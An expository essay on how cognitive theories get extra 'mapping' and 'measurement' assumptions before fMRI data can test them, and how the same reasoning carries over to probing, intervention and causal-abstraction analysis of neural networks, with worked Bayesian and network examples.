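# Turning a hypothesis about an algorithm into predictions about internal activity, in brains and in neural networks

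## What it means to embellish a theory

A cognitive theory describes what information a mind uses to perform a task, which steps transform that information, and in what order. Psychologists usually state such theories in terms of memories, values, goals or rules, and test them against people's behaviour, such as their choices, errors and reaction times. Since the 1990s they have also tested them against brain activity, mainly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation across the brain while a person works on a task. A theory about goals or memories does not by itself predict these changes, so psychologists have to add assumptions that turn it into a prediction about something measurable inside the system. The cognitive scientist Max Coltheart called this set of assumptions an embellishment.

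Researchers who study artificial neural networks similarly form a hypothesis about the algorithm a network has learned, then look inside the network for signs of it. They have a large advantage over brain scientists because they can read and overwrite any number the network computes. Whether they still need to embellish their hypotheses depends on what an embellishment contains, and brain scientists have been embellishing theories for longer.

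### Money now or money later

*How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, a guide for psychologists by Chatham and Badre, uses an example from research on waiting for rewards. People value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. According to one theory, two systems interact to produce this behaviour. One responds to immediate rewards, and the other calculates value rationally.

The economist David Laibson proposed a formula for such choices in 1997. A reward of value u is worth u if it comes now and βδᵗu if it comes after t days, where β and δ are numbers between 0 and 1. If β = 0.8 and δ = 0.999, a person prefers $20 today to $22 in a week, because the $22 is worth only 0.8 × 0.999⁷ × 22, or about $17.50, today. If both dates are two months later, the person prefers the $22, because β now reduces both amounts by the same proportion.

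A single mechanism that computed the whole formula would make exactly the same choices as two systems, an impulsive one reflected in β and a patient one reflected in δ. Even the assumption that there are two systems doesn't by itself predict what a brain scan will show. The neurons of both might be mixed together in one patch of cortex, in which case the scanner would show no difference between them.

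The prediction comes from adding an assumption to the theory, that separate neural systems track each kind of valuation. Chatham and Badre regard this assumption as the theory's most natural embellishment. If it holds, some brain regions should respond more when one of the options is money today, and a 2004 fMRI experiment they cite found regions that did. They count the result as some support for the theory but say that the specificity of the link needs further work.

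How much support the 2004 experiment gives depends on how the added assumption is worded. Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007), in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, pointed out that a region tracking a person's overall valuation would also respond more to immediate money, because people value immediate money more. As a stricter sign of an impulsive system, they wanted a region whose activity falls off with delay faster than the value implied by the person's choices, or at least two regions whose activity falls off at different rates. They offered ten people hundreds of choices between $20 at once and a larger sum after a delay of six hours to six months, and paid out some of the choices. They fitted a discount curve to each person's choices and compared it with activity in three brain areas that earlier work had tied to valuation, the same three in which the 2004 experiment had found its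 effect. The most impulsive subject discounted more than ten times as steeply as the most patient, yet in each person the activity in all three areas followed that person's own curve.

Both experiments tested the same cognitive theory. What differed was the assumption about how an impulsive system would show itself, and only the second version ruled out a single valuation signal. A defender of two systems can still answer that they do not occupy separate regions, and Glimcher and colleagues themselves grant that brain data cannot falsify a theory that is purely about choices. (Researchers disagree about whether a theory of that kind should be embellished at all.)

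### Coltheart's definition, and what behavioural tests already assume

In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013), Coltheart divided imaging research into two kinds. In the first, researchers try to locate a cognitive system in the brain, so they first need a theory that defines the system independently. In the second, they use imaging data to test a theory. Coltheart argued that a purely cognitive theory can't be tested this way until someone adds "explicit proposals about relationships between cognition and the brain", and that the test is only as good as those proposals are plausible.

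Chatham and Badre argue that psychologists have always had to embellish their theories, including when they test them with behavior alone. A theory of attention does not mention button presses, so anyone who tests it with reaction times needs an operational definition, a rule for measuring a concept in the theory. A neural embellishment does the same for measurements of neural activity. It can also be just as modest. Researchers can tie a process to activity in one region without mapping the wiring, just as they can define memory strength as the share of words a person recalls without giving a full mechanism of recall.

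### From the task to the BOLD signal

Chatham and Badre lay the assumptions out as a chain of functions, each of which takes the output of the one before.

An experimenter changes some feature of the task, such as the date of the earlier payment, and assumes that the change raises or lowers the demand on some cognitive process. Most researchers assume this relation is linear with an unknown slope, though it may curve or even reverse direction. The theory then specifies which processes the change affects. Moving the earlier payment to today might engage the impulsive system without affecting the calculating one, or it might also make the decision easier and so reduce the demand on the calculating system.

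A behavioural study also needs a function from process to behaviour, which can be less obvious than it looks. Chatham and Badre mention Egeth and Dagenbach's 1991 work on visual search. Degrading the items on a display slows identification linearly, but people can identify several items in parallel, so their reaction times increase by less than the sum of the delays for the individual items.

In an fMRI study, the researcher instead assumes a relation between the cognitive demand of a process and neural activity, more exactly activity around the synapses, the junctions where neurons receive their input. In the simplest case, the average activity of one region, which may serve other processes too, rises linearly with demand. Researchers have also tied demand to the place where activity peaks along the front-to-back axis of the prefrontal cortex, to the variability of activity in a region,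 to its correlation with activity elsewhere, and to the information that a statistical classifier can extract from it.

The last function goes from neural activity to the recording. The scanner does not detect neurons. It detects the BOLD signal (for "blood-oxygen-level-dependent"), a change in blood oxygenation that follows neural activity with a delay, and it does so separately for each voxel, a small box of brain tissue whose sides, according to the review *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, measure in the range of millimetres. If a(s) is the neural activity at time s, the usual model of the BOLD signal y at time t is

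y(t) = Σₛ a(s) · h(t − s) + noise

where h, the haemodynamic response function, is the blood's response to a single brief burst of activity. It climbs for around five seconds, sinks, and dips below its starting level before it recovers. According to the formula, twice the activity gives twice the response, a later burst gives the same response later, and overlapping responses add up. There are known exceptions, but Chatham and Badre consider this link comparatively simple. For them the difficulty lies mostly in the step before it, from a cognitive process to a pattern of neural activity in space and time.

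The mapping assumption is the part of an embellishment that specifies which internal activity carries a variable of the theory, and in what form. The measurement assumption specifies how that activity produces the recorded signal. Either assumption can be false even if the theory is true. In the money example, the mapping assumption is that average activity in the ventral striatum rises with the value that the impulsive system assigns. The measurement assumption is that the BOLD signal there is the same activity, delayed and smeared out by h.

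### Linking propositions in vision science

Vision scientists had spelled out the mapping half before fMRI existed. In the early 1980s Davida Teller, building on earlier work by Giles Brindley, drew up a set of "linking propositions". *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"* (Movshon, 2013) quotes the template for the testable ones from her 1984 paper. The template is roughly that people perceive X whenever neurons Y are in states Z. For example, X might be leftward motion, Y the neurons of area MT (a region of visual cortex that responds to movement), and Z the condition that the neurons tuned to leftward motion are the most active.

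The X in Teller's proposition is a perceptual experience, whereas a mapping assumption concerns a variable in a theory, such as the value of an option. The proposition and the assumption otherwise have the same structure, and both can fail in the same way. Movshon reports that people sometimes see motion directly counter to what activity in MT predicts. This is evidence against the proposition that perceived motion arises only in MT, but it has little bearing on theories of how motion perception works.

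Movshon also worries about the template itself. Teller and her colleague Edward Pugh had supposed that a single stage of processing, the "bridge locus", forms the immediate basis of perception, and that activity elsewhere in the visual system is not necessary for it. They pictured vision as a series of maps, each turning the state of one stage into the state of the next. Anatomists have since found at least two thirds of all possible connections between the visual areas of the cortex, so information can take many routes, some of them backwards. Movshon thinks the bridge locus in a real brain is too complex and shapeless to be of much use, though he does not call the idea false. It may therefore be a mistake, when making a mapping assumption, to expect the variable to be in any one place.

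### When the instrument misleads

The measurement half can cause more problems than the simple formula for the BOLD signal suggests, partly because the formula is hard to invert. As Chatham and Badre explain, a tiny response at a given moment may be the peak of the response to an equally tiny burst of activity, or the tail of the response to a much larger, earlier burst.

Voxels cause a different problem because each one averages over tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. In the primary visual cortex, neurons that prefer horizontal lines lie close to neurons that prefer vertical ones, so a voxel pools the two and loses most of the difference. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, construct a worst case with eight images made of small bars. The pairs of images that activate the most different sets of neurons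 produce the most similar voxel patterns. A researcher who treated voxels as a fair sample of neurons would reject the right theory, even with the right mapping assumption.

Their remedy is to state the measurement assumption as a separate model, which takes the activity that a theory predicts and simulates what the scanner would record. To check the method, they needed a system whose internal activity they already knew, so they treated AlexNet, an artificial network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, as if it were a brain. Each simulated voxel was a weighted average of activity over a small neighbourhood in one of five layers of the network. The method could identify which layer had produced these blurred data, even without being given the width of the blur.

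### The same chain for a neural network

AlexNet's internal activity can be read without a scanner, so Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen had to simulate one. An artificial neural network is a long calculation. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is called an activation, a word also used for a whole vector (an ordered list) of such numbers.

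Most language models are transformers, a type of network that splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its own output to them:

new vector = old vector + output of the layer

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. In a large model it has thousands of components, and each layer can use what any earlier layer added.

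Suppose a small transformer has learned to answer questions about whether to take money now or later. One hypothesis is that it first computes the present value of the delayed sum, V = A / (1 + kD), where A is the amount in dollars, D is the delay in days and k is a constant. It then compares V with the $20 on offer today. (The formula gives a hyperbolic curve, the type that fitted Glimcher and colleagues' human subjects.) With k = 0.01, $30 in 40 days is worth about $21.40, so the answer is "later". If the delay is 100 days, V drops to $15 and the answer is "now". A network that had only learned a few rules of thumb, such as refusing any delay above 50 days unless the sum is very large, could give the same answers to most questions, so it makes sense to examine the network's internal activity.

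For a network, the chain begins much as it does for a person. The researcher changes the delay in the question, and the hypothesis implies that V falls from 21.40 to 15. But V is a variable of the algorithm, and nothing in the network is labeled V. The researcher has to add an assumption about where V is, for example that it is the component of the residual stream vector along a certain direction, after the fourth layer, at the last token of the question. This mapping assumption fits Teller's template almost unchanged: V has the value X whenever the activations Y are in the states Z.

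Researchers can test such an assumption with two tools. One is a probe, a small model trained to read a variable off recorded activations. In the simplest case, it estimates V as w · x + b, where x is the activation vector. Training fits the direction w and the constant b to a set of questions for which the researcher has worked out V. If the probe is accurate on new questions, the vector contains information about V in that form. This does not show that the network uses the information. The question states both the amount and the delay, so something closely related to V may be present as a by-product.

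To test whether the network uses V, a researcher can intervene by overwriting an activation partway through the calculation and letting the remaining layers run on the altered value. For example, the researcher could give the network the question with the 40-day delay, set the component along w to the value it has when the delay is 100 days, and change nothing else. If the network uses V, and V is where the mapping assumption puts it, the answer should switch from "later" to "now". In living people, the nearest equivalent is something like transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a magnetic pulse through the skull and disturbs many neurons at once.

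The chain for the network has no counterpart to the BOLD signal. The software copies the activations into a file, and the numbers in the file are the numbers that the next layer works with. There is no delay, no blur and no sampling, so the measurement assumption all but disappears. (How far such complete access gets a researcher in practice is a separate matter.)

The researcher still needs a mapping assumption, which is the part that Chatham and Badre found hard. The hypothesis about V does not specify a layer, a token or a direction, whether the network holds V itself or its logarithm, or whether V lies along one direction or is spread over several positions in some complicated way. If the intervention leaves the answer unchanged, the researcher may conclude that the network does not compute V, or that V was somewhere else, much as a defender of two systems could after the experiment by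 Glimcher and colleagues. The researcher can search more widely and allow more complicated translations from activations to V, but the activations also carry the amount and the delay, and a sufficiently complicated translation could compute V from those when the network does not. So the researcher has to decide how complicated a translation to allow, even with exact recordings.

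## Arguments over whether a cognitive theory must predict brain signals

Everyone in this debate agrees that the mind depends on the brain. The sceptics doubt that a theory of how the mind works implies anything about which parts of the brain are active. If it doesn't, embellishing it with predictions about brain activity only adds a second theory, about the brain, and psychologists learn nothing about the first theory by testing the second.

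### Where the carburettor sits

In a 1999 essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that he could not see why anyone but a surgeon should care where in the brain each mental function happens. He did think it worth asking whether different functions happen in different places, because the answer bears on an old dispute over whether all thinking uses the same basic elements or each kind has its own machinery. To explain why the locations themselves didn't interest him, he used the example of a carburettor. Someone who knows that it mixes air into the petrol understands what it contributes to the engine, and learning where it sits doesn't add to that understanding.

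One reader, Graham Kemp, wrote that it would help to learn that the carburettor connects to the inlet port. Another, Benjamin Martin Bly, objected that imaging can show how regions work together. Fodor answered that he was complaining about maps of what lights up when, and that the difference was roughly between a scientist with a hypothesis and one with only a camera. His answer is compatible with imaging studies that start from a hypothesis.

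A more general argument rests on multiple realizability, the idea that many different mechanisms can carry out one algorithm. The same sorting program can run on chips with quite different layouts, so a picture of the busy transistors on one chip seems a poor guide to the steps of the program. Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, quotes a 2004 passage in which Coltheart set out an extreme version of this view. According to it, facts about the brain place no constraint on theories of mental information processing, just as knowledge of a computer's hardware reveals nothing serious about its software. (Some philosophers go further and argue that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system runs any algorithm.)

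### Predictions that a theory does not have to make

Page argues in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006) that most cognitive theories make no necessary predictions about brain images. Researchers who use fMRI often defend the BOLD signal as one more thing to measure, alongside reaction time and accuracy. Page replies that a participant's body temperature can be measured too, but psychologists ignore it because their theories make no predictions about it.

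Page asks the reader to imagine a colleague who sends a spreadsheet listing every stage of a detailed model of word production, with the brain area responsible for each stage in the next column. A day later the colleague apologises for misaligning the columns and sends a corrected version. He suggests that the reader's understanding of how people produce words would be exactly the same on both days.

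Page argues mainly against the psychologist Richard Henson's rule that two conditions differ in at least one function if they produce qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain. His counterexample is the auditory cortex, where high and low tones activate different places. Under Henson's rule, detecting a high tone and detecting a low tone would be two functions, although a psychologist might well regard them as one mechanism working on different inputs. Any two stimuli that a person can tell apart must differ somewhere in the brain activity they cause, so as scanners improve, the rule would produce a new function for every such pair.

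Activity may also be a by-product. Psychologists disagree about whether people must access a number's meaning to read a numeral aloud. If a region that represents number meaning becomes active during reading, a theorist who thinks the meaning is unnecessary can reply that it comes to mind anyway but plays no part in the reading. Page also questions the measurement assumption, arguing that the BOLD signal mainly reflects a region's input and internal processing, so the signal might rise because other areas are suppressing the region's function.

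Henson replied to the tones example that a scan could decide between two theories of pitch detection if each specified its neural mechanism precisely. Page accepts that it might, but he thinks few cognitive theories could be that precise. He also thinks any theory detailed enough to predict a BOLD signal would very likely predict some difference in behaviour, which a psychologist could test without a scanner.

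### Adding a premise about the brain

Chatham and Badre think that the strongest versions of scepticism about testing cognitive theories with brain data are true by definition. If a theory contains only cognitive terms, no fact about the brain can count for or against it, not even the discovery that all thinking takes place in the nerves of the bladder.

In 2006, Coltheart asked for two purely psychological theories, one predicting a pattern of imaging data and the other predicting its absence. Roskies argues that nobody could have met this challenge as worded, because a purely psychological theory describes only inputs, outputs and functions, so it cannot predict either the pattern or its absence.

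Roskies repairs it by adding a weak premise, that activity in different brain structures is evidence, though not proof, of different functions. She applies it to two theories of attention that the neuropsychologist Carlo Umiltà had put to Coltheart. One theory holds that a single cognitive system governs both the attention people direct deliberately and the attention that outside events attract, and the other holds that there are two systems. Umiltà took the involvement of two brain networks as support for the second theory. Coltheart replied that one could replace "cognitive system" with "brain system" in both theories without changing anything else in the paper, so they were really theories about the brain. Roskies compares this to complaining that a statement about whales is really about octopuses because replacing the word "whales" with "octopuses" would make it so. With her premise added,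 Umiltà's finding does favour two systems.

The argument now depends on the premise that there is some systematic mapping from psychological function to brain structure. Coltheart said he accepted it, and Henson admitted that it worried him more than the status of any particular example. In its favour, Roskies points out that damage to one part of the brain often disrupts one ability and spares others. Her version allows exceptions, so Page's example of the tones does not refute it, but this also means it lends only modest support in any single case.

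Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher (2013), in *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories*, argue that imaging can help settle a dispute between theories that make no predictions about brain regions. Their best example is a 1999 experiment by Kathleen O'Craven, Paul Downing and Kanwisher on what attention selects: a location, a feature such as motion, or a whole object. Each picture showed a transparent face on top of a house, and one of the two moved. When people attended to the motion of the house, activity rose in the region specialised for motion and, compared with the region for faces, in the region that responds to houses. This result fits the theory that attention selects whole objects. Attention to a location should have favoured neither the face nor the house, because they were in the same place, and attention to motion alone should not have affected the response to houses.

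The argument does not depend on where in the brain the house region lies. The experiment did need a mapping assumption, that activity in that region indicates that the brain is processing houses. But earlier experiments had tested this assumption, and supporters of all three theories could accept it. A theorist who has to invent an embellishment for the theory under test is in a worse position.

Other replies concern the kind of prediction a theory can make. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, a study that predicted activity in new tasks from experts' lists of the mental processes involved, grants that cognitive theories rarely predict where activity will occur. But they nearly always predict which tasks share processes, and so which tasks should produce similar maps. Mather and colleagues describe a case in which such an overlap led to a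 new prediction about behaviour. Brain scans had shown that people use the same networks to imagine the future as to remember the past. These networks work less well in older adults, so researchers predicted that older people would imagine the future in less detail, and a later experiment confirmed this. Page had invited examples of imaging that changed how psychologists study behaviour, and this seems to be one. He could still say that the scans only suggested the prediction, and that it took a behavioural experiment to test it.

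### Theories that behaviour cannot separate

In arguing that a detailed theory can be tested without a scanner, Page assumes that behavioural data will eventually distinguish it from its rivals. Psychologists have often found that they do not. A model that processes several items at once can predict the same average reaction times as one that processes them one after another, if the second has suitable settings. Chatham and Badre call this model mimicry, and they propose testing the models on a kind of data that nobody used to build them. Two theories that have been adjusted for years to fit the same behaviour may predict different brain activity, once theorists add detail to at least one of them.

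They and Mather and colleagues both cite a review by the psychologist Anthony Greenwald of 13 well-known theoretical controversies. According to Mather and colleagues, researchers had clearly resolved only one of the 13, using neuroimaging. One case out of 13 is weak evidence for imaging, but it suggests that more behavioural data would not have been enough to resolve many of the others.

Chatham and Badre reply to the argument from multiple realizability that many possible implementations are not infinitely many. Their example is the dispute over mental images. In one theory, a person who pictures a cat manipulates something like a description. In another, the image is at least partly laid out like a picture. A description could be held in many parts of the cortex, but probably not in the primary visual cortex, where neurons encode visual features in a picture-like way. If people need that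 area to form mental images, that is evidence against a purely descriptive theory, even though the theory makes no claims about the brain. The argument uses a mapping assumption that excludes one area and leaves the rest open. A defender of the descriptive theory has to dispute this account of the visual cortex and cannot simply declare the finding irrelevant.

### One planning process or two

Chatham and Badre's fullest example of mimicry concerns planning. Two features make a problem hard to plan. The first is search depth, which is how much the steps depend on one another, so that the planner has to think through intermediate moves. In cooking a three-course dinner, for example, two dishes may need the same pan, and the cook has to plan time to wash it. The second is the ambiguity of the goal, which is how much the desired end state leaves the order of the steps open. The order of the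 courses is obvious, but the goal doesn't settle the order in which to serve the side dishes.

In a version of the Tower of London, a standard planning puzzle, two features of a problem each lengthen reaction times, and their effects roughly add up. This pattern could come from two separate processes that each add time, or from a single process that takes longer whenever a problem is harder for any reason.

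Kaller, Rahm, Spreer and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociable contributions of left and right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in planning*, used fMRI to compare the two sides of a region in the upper outer part of the frontal lobes. The left side responded more to ambiguity than to depth, and the right side showed the reverse, a pattern called a crossover double dissociation. This is stronger evidence that the two sides serve different processes than a difference in one region alone, which could arise if both regions served the same process and one was more responsive. The nearby frontal eye fields did not show the effect, so it was not a general property of that part of the brain.

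Chatham and Badre consider the result clearly more consistent with two processes, but they also show how a single process could produce it. Suppose that all planning consists of looking ahead some number of moves, and that the left region is most active when this number is small and the right region when it is large. If ambiguity increases the number a little and depth increases it a lot, the scanner will record the same double dissociation.

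To make this alternative implausible, they propose a factorial design that varies ambiguity and depth independently, giving four conditions. If there are two processes, the left region should respond whenever ambiguity is high and the right region whenever depth is high, regardless of the other factor. The table shows this pattern next to illustrative numbers for the single-process account, in which ambiguity adds one move and depth adds three.

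| Condition | Moves to look ahead | Left region | Right region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither high | 2 | low | low |
| Ambiguity high | 3 | high | low |
| Depth high | 5 | low | high |
| Both high | 6 | high | high |

In the table, activity in the left region rises, falls and rises again as the number of moves grows. A theorist who believes in one process would have to explain why activity reverses direction twice. If ambiguity added more moves than depth did, the two middle rows would swap places and the right region would show the zigzag instead. Chatham and Badre doubt that anyone could justify such a pattern on theoretical grounds.

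Their argument assumes that the two demands add together. If a problem with both features needed fewer moves of look-ahead than a deep problem without ambiguity, the bottom row would move up between the two middle ones. The left region would then rise and fall only once, and the right region would only rise. It would be odd for an extra difficulty to reduce the need to look ahead, and the roughly additive reaction times are evidence against it, but the factorial design does not rule it out.

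Page could raise a different objection. He had already argued that when two regions respond differently but behaviour shows no qualitative difference, the natural conclusion is that the brain can perform the same function in two places. Roskies would answer that this is possible but less likely than two functions. The factorial design cannot settle their disagreement, because it tests whether the demands lie on one axis and assumes that different axes mean different processes. Kaller and colleagues took the two features from earlier experiments and set out to learn what each side of the brain contributes. It is Chatham and Badre who treat the result as a test of how many processes there are.

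### The consistency fallacy

In 1997 Edward Smith and John Jonides reported that verbal and spatial working memory, the short-term storage of words and of positions, involve different parts of the brain. As Roskies recounts, Coltheart concluded that this result did not support a theory with two separate memory systems, although it appears to. He reasoned that the theory would also have been compatible with activity in the same regions, since two systems might occupy the same tissue, and so no result could have contradicted it.

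Coltheart later called the mistake the consistency fallacy. In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* he required researchers to show that some other possible outcome would have falsified the theory's predictions. He had helped survey fMRI studies of cognition published in eight journals between 2007 and 2011. According to Mather and colleagues' summary of the survey, 89% of the studies aimed to locate a process and 11% to test a theory, and around half of those testing a theory committed the fallacy.

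Chatham and Badre deny that it is a fallacy, because evidence can change how probable a theory is without contradicting anything. Suppose a researcher thinks an embellished theory and its rival equally likely. The embellished theory gives a certain result, such as activity in the prefrontal cortex during a memory task, a probability of 0.8. The rival makes no claim about the brain, so the researcher gives the result a probability of 0.5 if the rival is true. According to Bayes' rule, the probability of the embellished theory once the result has appeared is

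(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

If the result fails to appear, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29

Either outcome shifts the odds between the two theories without refuting either one. The rival theory predicted nothing, but its probability still changes because the two probabilities have to add up to one.

The calculation refutes Coltheart's requirement as he worded it, but a milder one follows from the same arithmetic. A result can raise the probability of a theory only if its absence would have lowered it, so a researcher who claims support must be able to name an outcome that would have counted against the theory. Smith and Jonides could have met this requirement if a theory of two systems makes activity in different regions more likely than a theory of one system does. They would not have needed to show that two systems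 can never share a region.

The support also depends on how probable the result is under the rival theory. The calculation uses 0.5 for a theory that makes no predictions about the brain. But a psychologist who holds such a theory may know that the prefrontal cortex is active in many demanding tasks, and so expect it to be active here too, with probability 0.8. The embellished theory's probability after the result is then 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5, the same as before. The absence of the result would not change it either. Chatham (2013), in *The consistency fallacy and failures of theory embellishment*, concedes that data offer no evidence when each outcome is equally likely under all the theories, but he blames this on a failure to develop or embellish the theories sufficiently.

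Much of Coltheart's objection therefore still applies in practice. Reporting activity where a theory predicted it does not show that the theory has gained support unless the report also considers how likely that activity would be if the theory were false. Researchers can sometimes estimate this likelihood. The psychologist Scott Brown describes in *Common ground for behavioural and neuroimaging research* (2012) how Russell Poldrack used a database of published scans to calculate how strongly activity in a small part of the left frontal lobe indicates that a person is processing language. In the best case, the activity was 4.5 times as likely with language processing as without it, so observing it would raise a 50% probability of language processing to 82%. In the example above, the ratio is only 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6.

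The timing of the embellishment matters as well. Brown discusses ACT-R, a theory of the mind's components that began without any reference to the brain. When researchers first linked its memory retrieval component to the left prefrontal cortex, they chose the region because its activity fitted. Had another region fitted better, they would presumably have chosen that one, so the first study could hardly have gone against the theory. The link became a prediction that could fail only in the experiments that followed. (The same goes for any search of the whole brain for a signal that matches a theoretical quantity.)

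### What a failed prediction refutes

So far we have given the embellished theory a single probability. A psychologist wants to evaluate the theory without the embellishment, but a prediction could fail because either the theory or the embellishment is wrong. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

Suppose that a researcher gives the theory a probability of 0.8 and the embellishment 0.5, and that the two are independent. If both are true, which has a probability of 0.4, the result is certain. If either is false, it has a probability of 0.5. The result then fails to appear. The probability of this was 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and it can happen with a true theory only if the embellishment is false:

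- theory: (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3 ≈ 0.67
- embellishment: (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3 ≈ 0.17

The failed prediction only slightly lowers the probability of the theory but makes the embellishment very unlikely, because the embellishment was less probable to begin with. A successful prediction would have raised the theory's probability only from 0.80 to 0.86. The next table repeats the calculation for less and more probable embellishments.

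| Embellishment before | Theory after a failure | Embellishment after a failure | Theory after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The experiment provides almost no evidence for or against the theory if the embellishment is speculative. When the embellishment is secure, the same failed prediction lowers the theory's probability from 0.80 to 0.17. The regions for faces and houses were so useful in the experiment on attention because they allowed a secure embellishment.

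The top row resembles the guess that a small transformer stores the value of a delayed reward along a particular direction after its fourth layer. The guess starts with a low probability because the network could store the value in many other layers and directions, so a failed intervention counts heavily against the guess but hardly at all against the hypothesis that the network computes the value.

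The calculation treats the theory and the embellishment as independent, and they may not be. Chatham and Badre's example is a 2012 experiment on working memory by Derek Nee and Joshua Brown. Working memory must sometimes hold information steady and sometimes replace it quickly. These demands conflict, so some theorists have proposed separate processes for maintenance and updating. The embellishment was that updating involves a distinct interaction between brain regions, particularly between the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Nee and Brown tested whether activity in these regions was more closely coupled when people updated their memory than when they only maintained it.

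It did, but only for abstract information, which bore very indirectly on the response. When people updated more concrete information, which could specify the response directly, the prefrontal cortex became more closely coupled with the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head.

A defender of the theory could explain the unexpected half of the result by changing only the embellishment, so that the brain can update working memory through either the basal ganglia or the parietal cortex. Chatham and Badre call this revision seemingly innocuous. But other studies suggest that the parietal cortex also helps to maintain information. If one area can do both jobs, there is less reason to believe that the conflict between them requires a division of labour, which was the theory's starting point. The defender could then add another untested assumption, either that the two jobs belong to different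 parts of the parietal cortex, too close together for this experiment to separate, or that the area does different work at different levels of activity.

The alternative is to revise the theory, which may be incomplete because it doesn't include an effect of abstractness on updating. Nee and Brown suggest that the results may fit better with theories in which attention shifts among items already in working memory.

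## How a hypothesis about a network's algorithm is stated so that it can be tested

If nobody states an embellishment exactly beforehand, it is easier to revise after a disappointing result. For neural networks, the most developed way to state one exactly is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes how a complicated system works. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it to answer the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation.

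Under this theory, a researcher has to specify an algorithm with named variables, an alignment map that translates the network's activations into those variables, and a set of permitted interventions on the network. These determine a prediction for every intervention in the set, so the researcher can't adjust the predictions after seeing the results.

### Two pairs of objects

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the theory with a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs stand in the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but other primates have not shown that they can. Some psychologists have argued that the task requires symbols and that neural networks would not generalise correctly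 on it.

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for the second pair. The output C is 1, meaning "same", if B₁ = B₂. A system could also answer correctly without computing B₁ or B₂, for example by storing all four objects and looking up the answer at the end.

To have a network that certainly uses the obvious algorithm, the philosophers wrote its weights by hand. Let each of the four inputs be 0 or 1. The first layer has four units:

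h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the difference between the first two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. Call it p, and call the corresponding difference for the second pair q. The second layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these and gives the last two a weight of −0.99, so

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

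The network's answer is "same" if y is 0 and "different" if y is greater. When both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is y. When only one matches, y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. When neither matches, the expression comes to −1.98, which the output unit turns into 0. (For inputs of 0 and 1, |p − q| would have been enough. The subtraction matters for other numbers, because two pairs can then both fail to match by different amounts.)

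The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 if the two units have equal values and 0 otherwise. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ by the same rule, and it sets C to 1 if y is 0. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second layer, so the map leaves it out. The map is a mapping assumption in the sense used for brains, but it is fully specified.

### The condition that an intervention tests

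Setting h₁ to 37 would give it a value that no input of zeros and ones produces and that has no meaning under the hypothesis. The permitted interventions are therefore usually interchange interventions, in which the researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, and replaces some activations with the values they take on another input, called the source.

Let N be the network, A the algorithm, i an intervention on the network and τ the alignment map. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted i,

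τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i))

Here run(N, i) is the complete set of values in the network after the intervention, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The researcher does not choose ω separately, because it follows from τ. For example, if i sets h₁ and h₂ to values that translate to B₁ = 0, then ω(i) sets B₁ to 0. The equation means that intervening on the network, letting it run and translating its state must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

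Suppose the base is (1,1),(0,0) and the source is (1,0),(0,0). Both pairs in the base match, so its answer is "same". We then insert the source's values of h₁ and h₂, which are 1 and 0, into the run on the base. Now p = 1 and q = 0, so y rises from 0 to 0.01 and the network's answer switches to "different". In the algorithm, B₁ takes the source's value, 0, while B₂ stays at 1. They are no longer equal, so the algorithm's answer also switches to "different".

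This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the source has the same second pair as the base. The intervention therefore recreates the network's state on the source, where the answer was already "different". The result would have been the same if h₁ and h₂ had carried the final answer. A better source is (1,0),(1,0), in which neither pair matches.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
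|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1),(0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | same |
| (1,0),(0,0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | different |
| (1,0),(1,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | same |
| (1,1),(0,0) with h₁, h₂ from (1,0),(1,0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | different |

The network answers "same" for both the base and the new source, but it answers "different" when the values of the two first-pair units are copied from the source into the base. The algorithm predicts this, whereas the hypothesis that these two units carry the final answer predicts "same".

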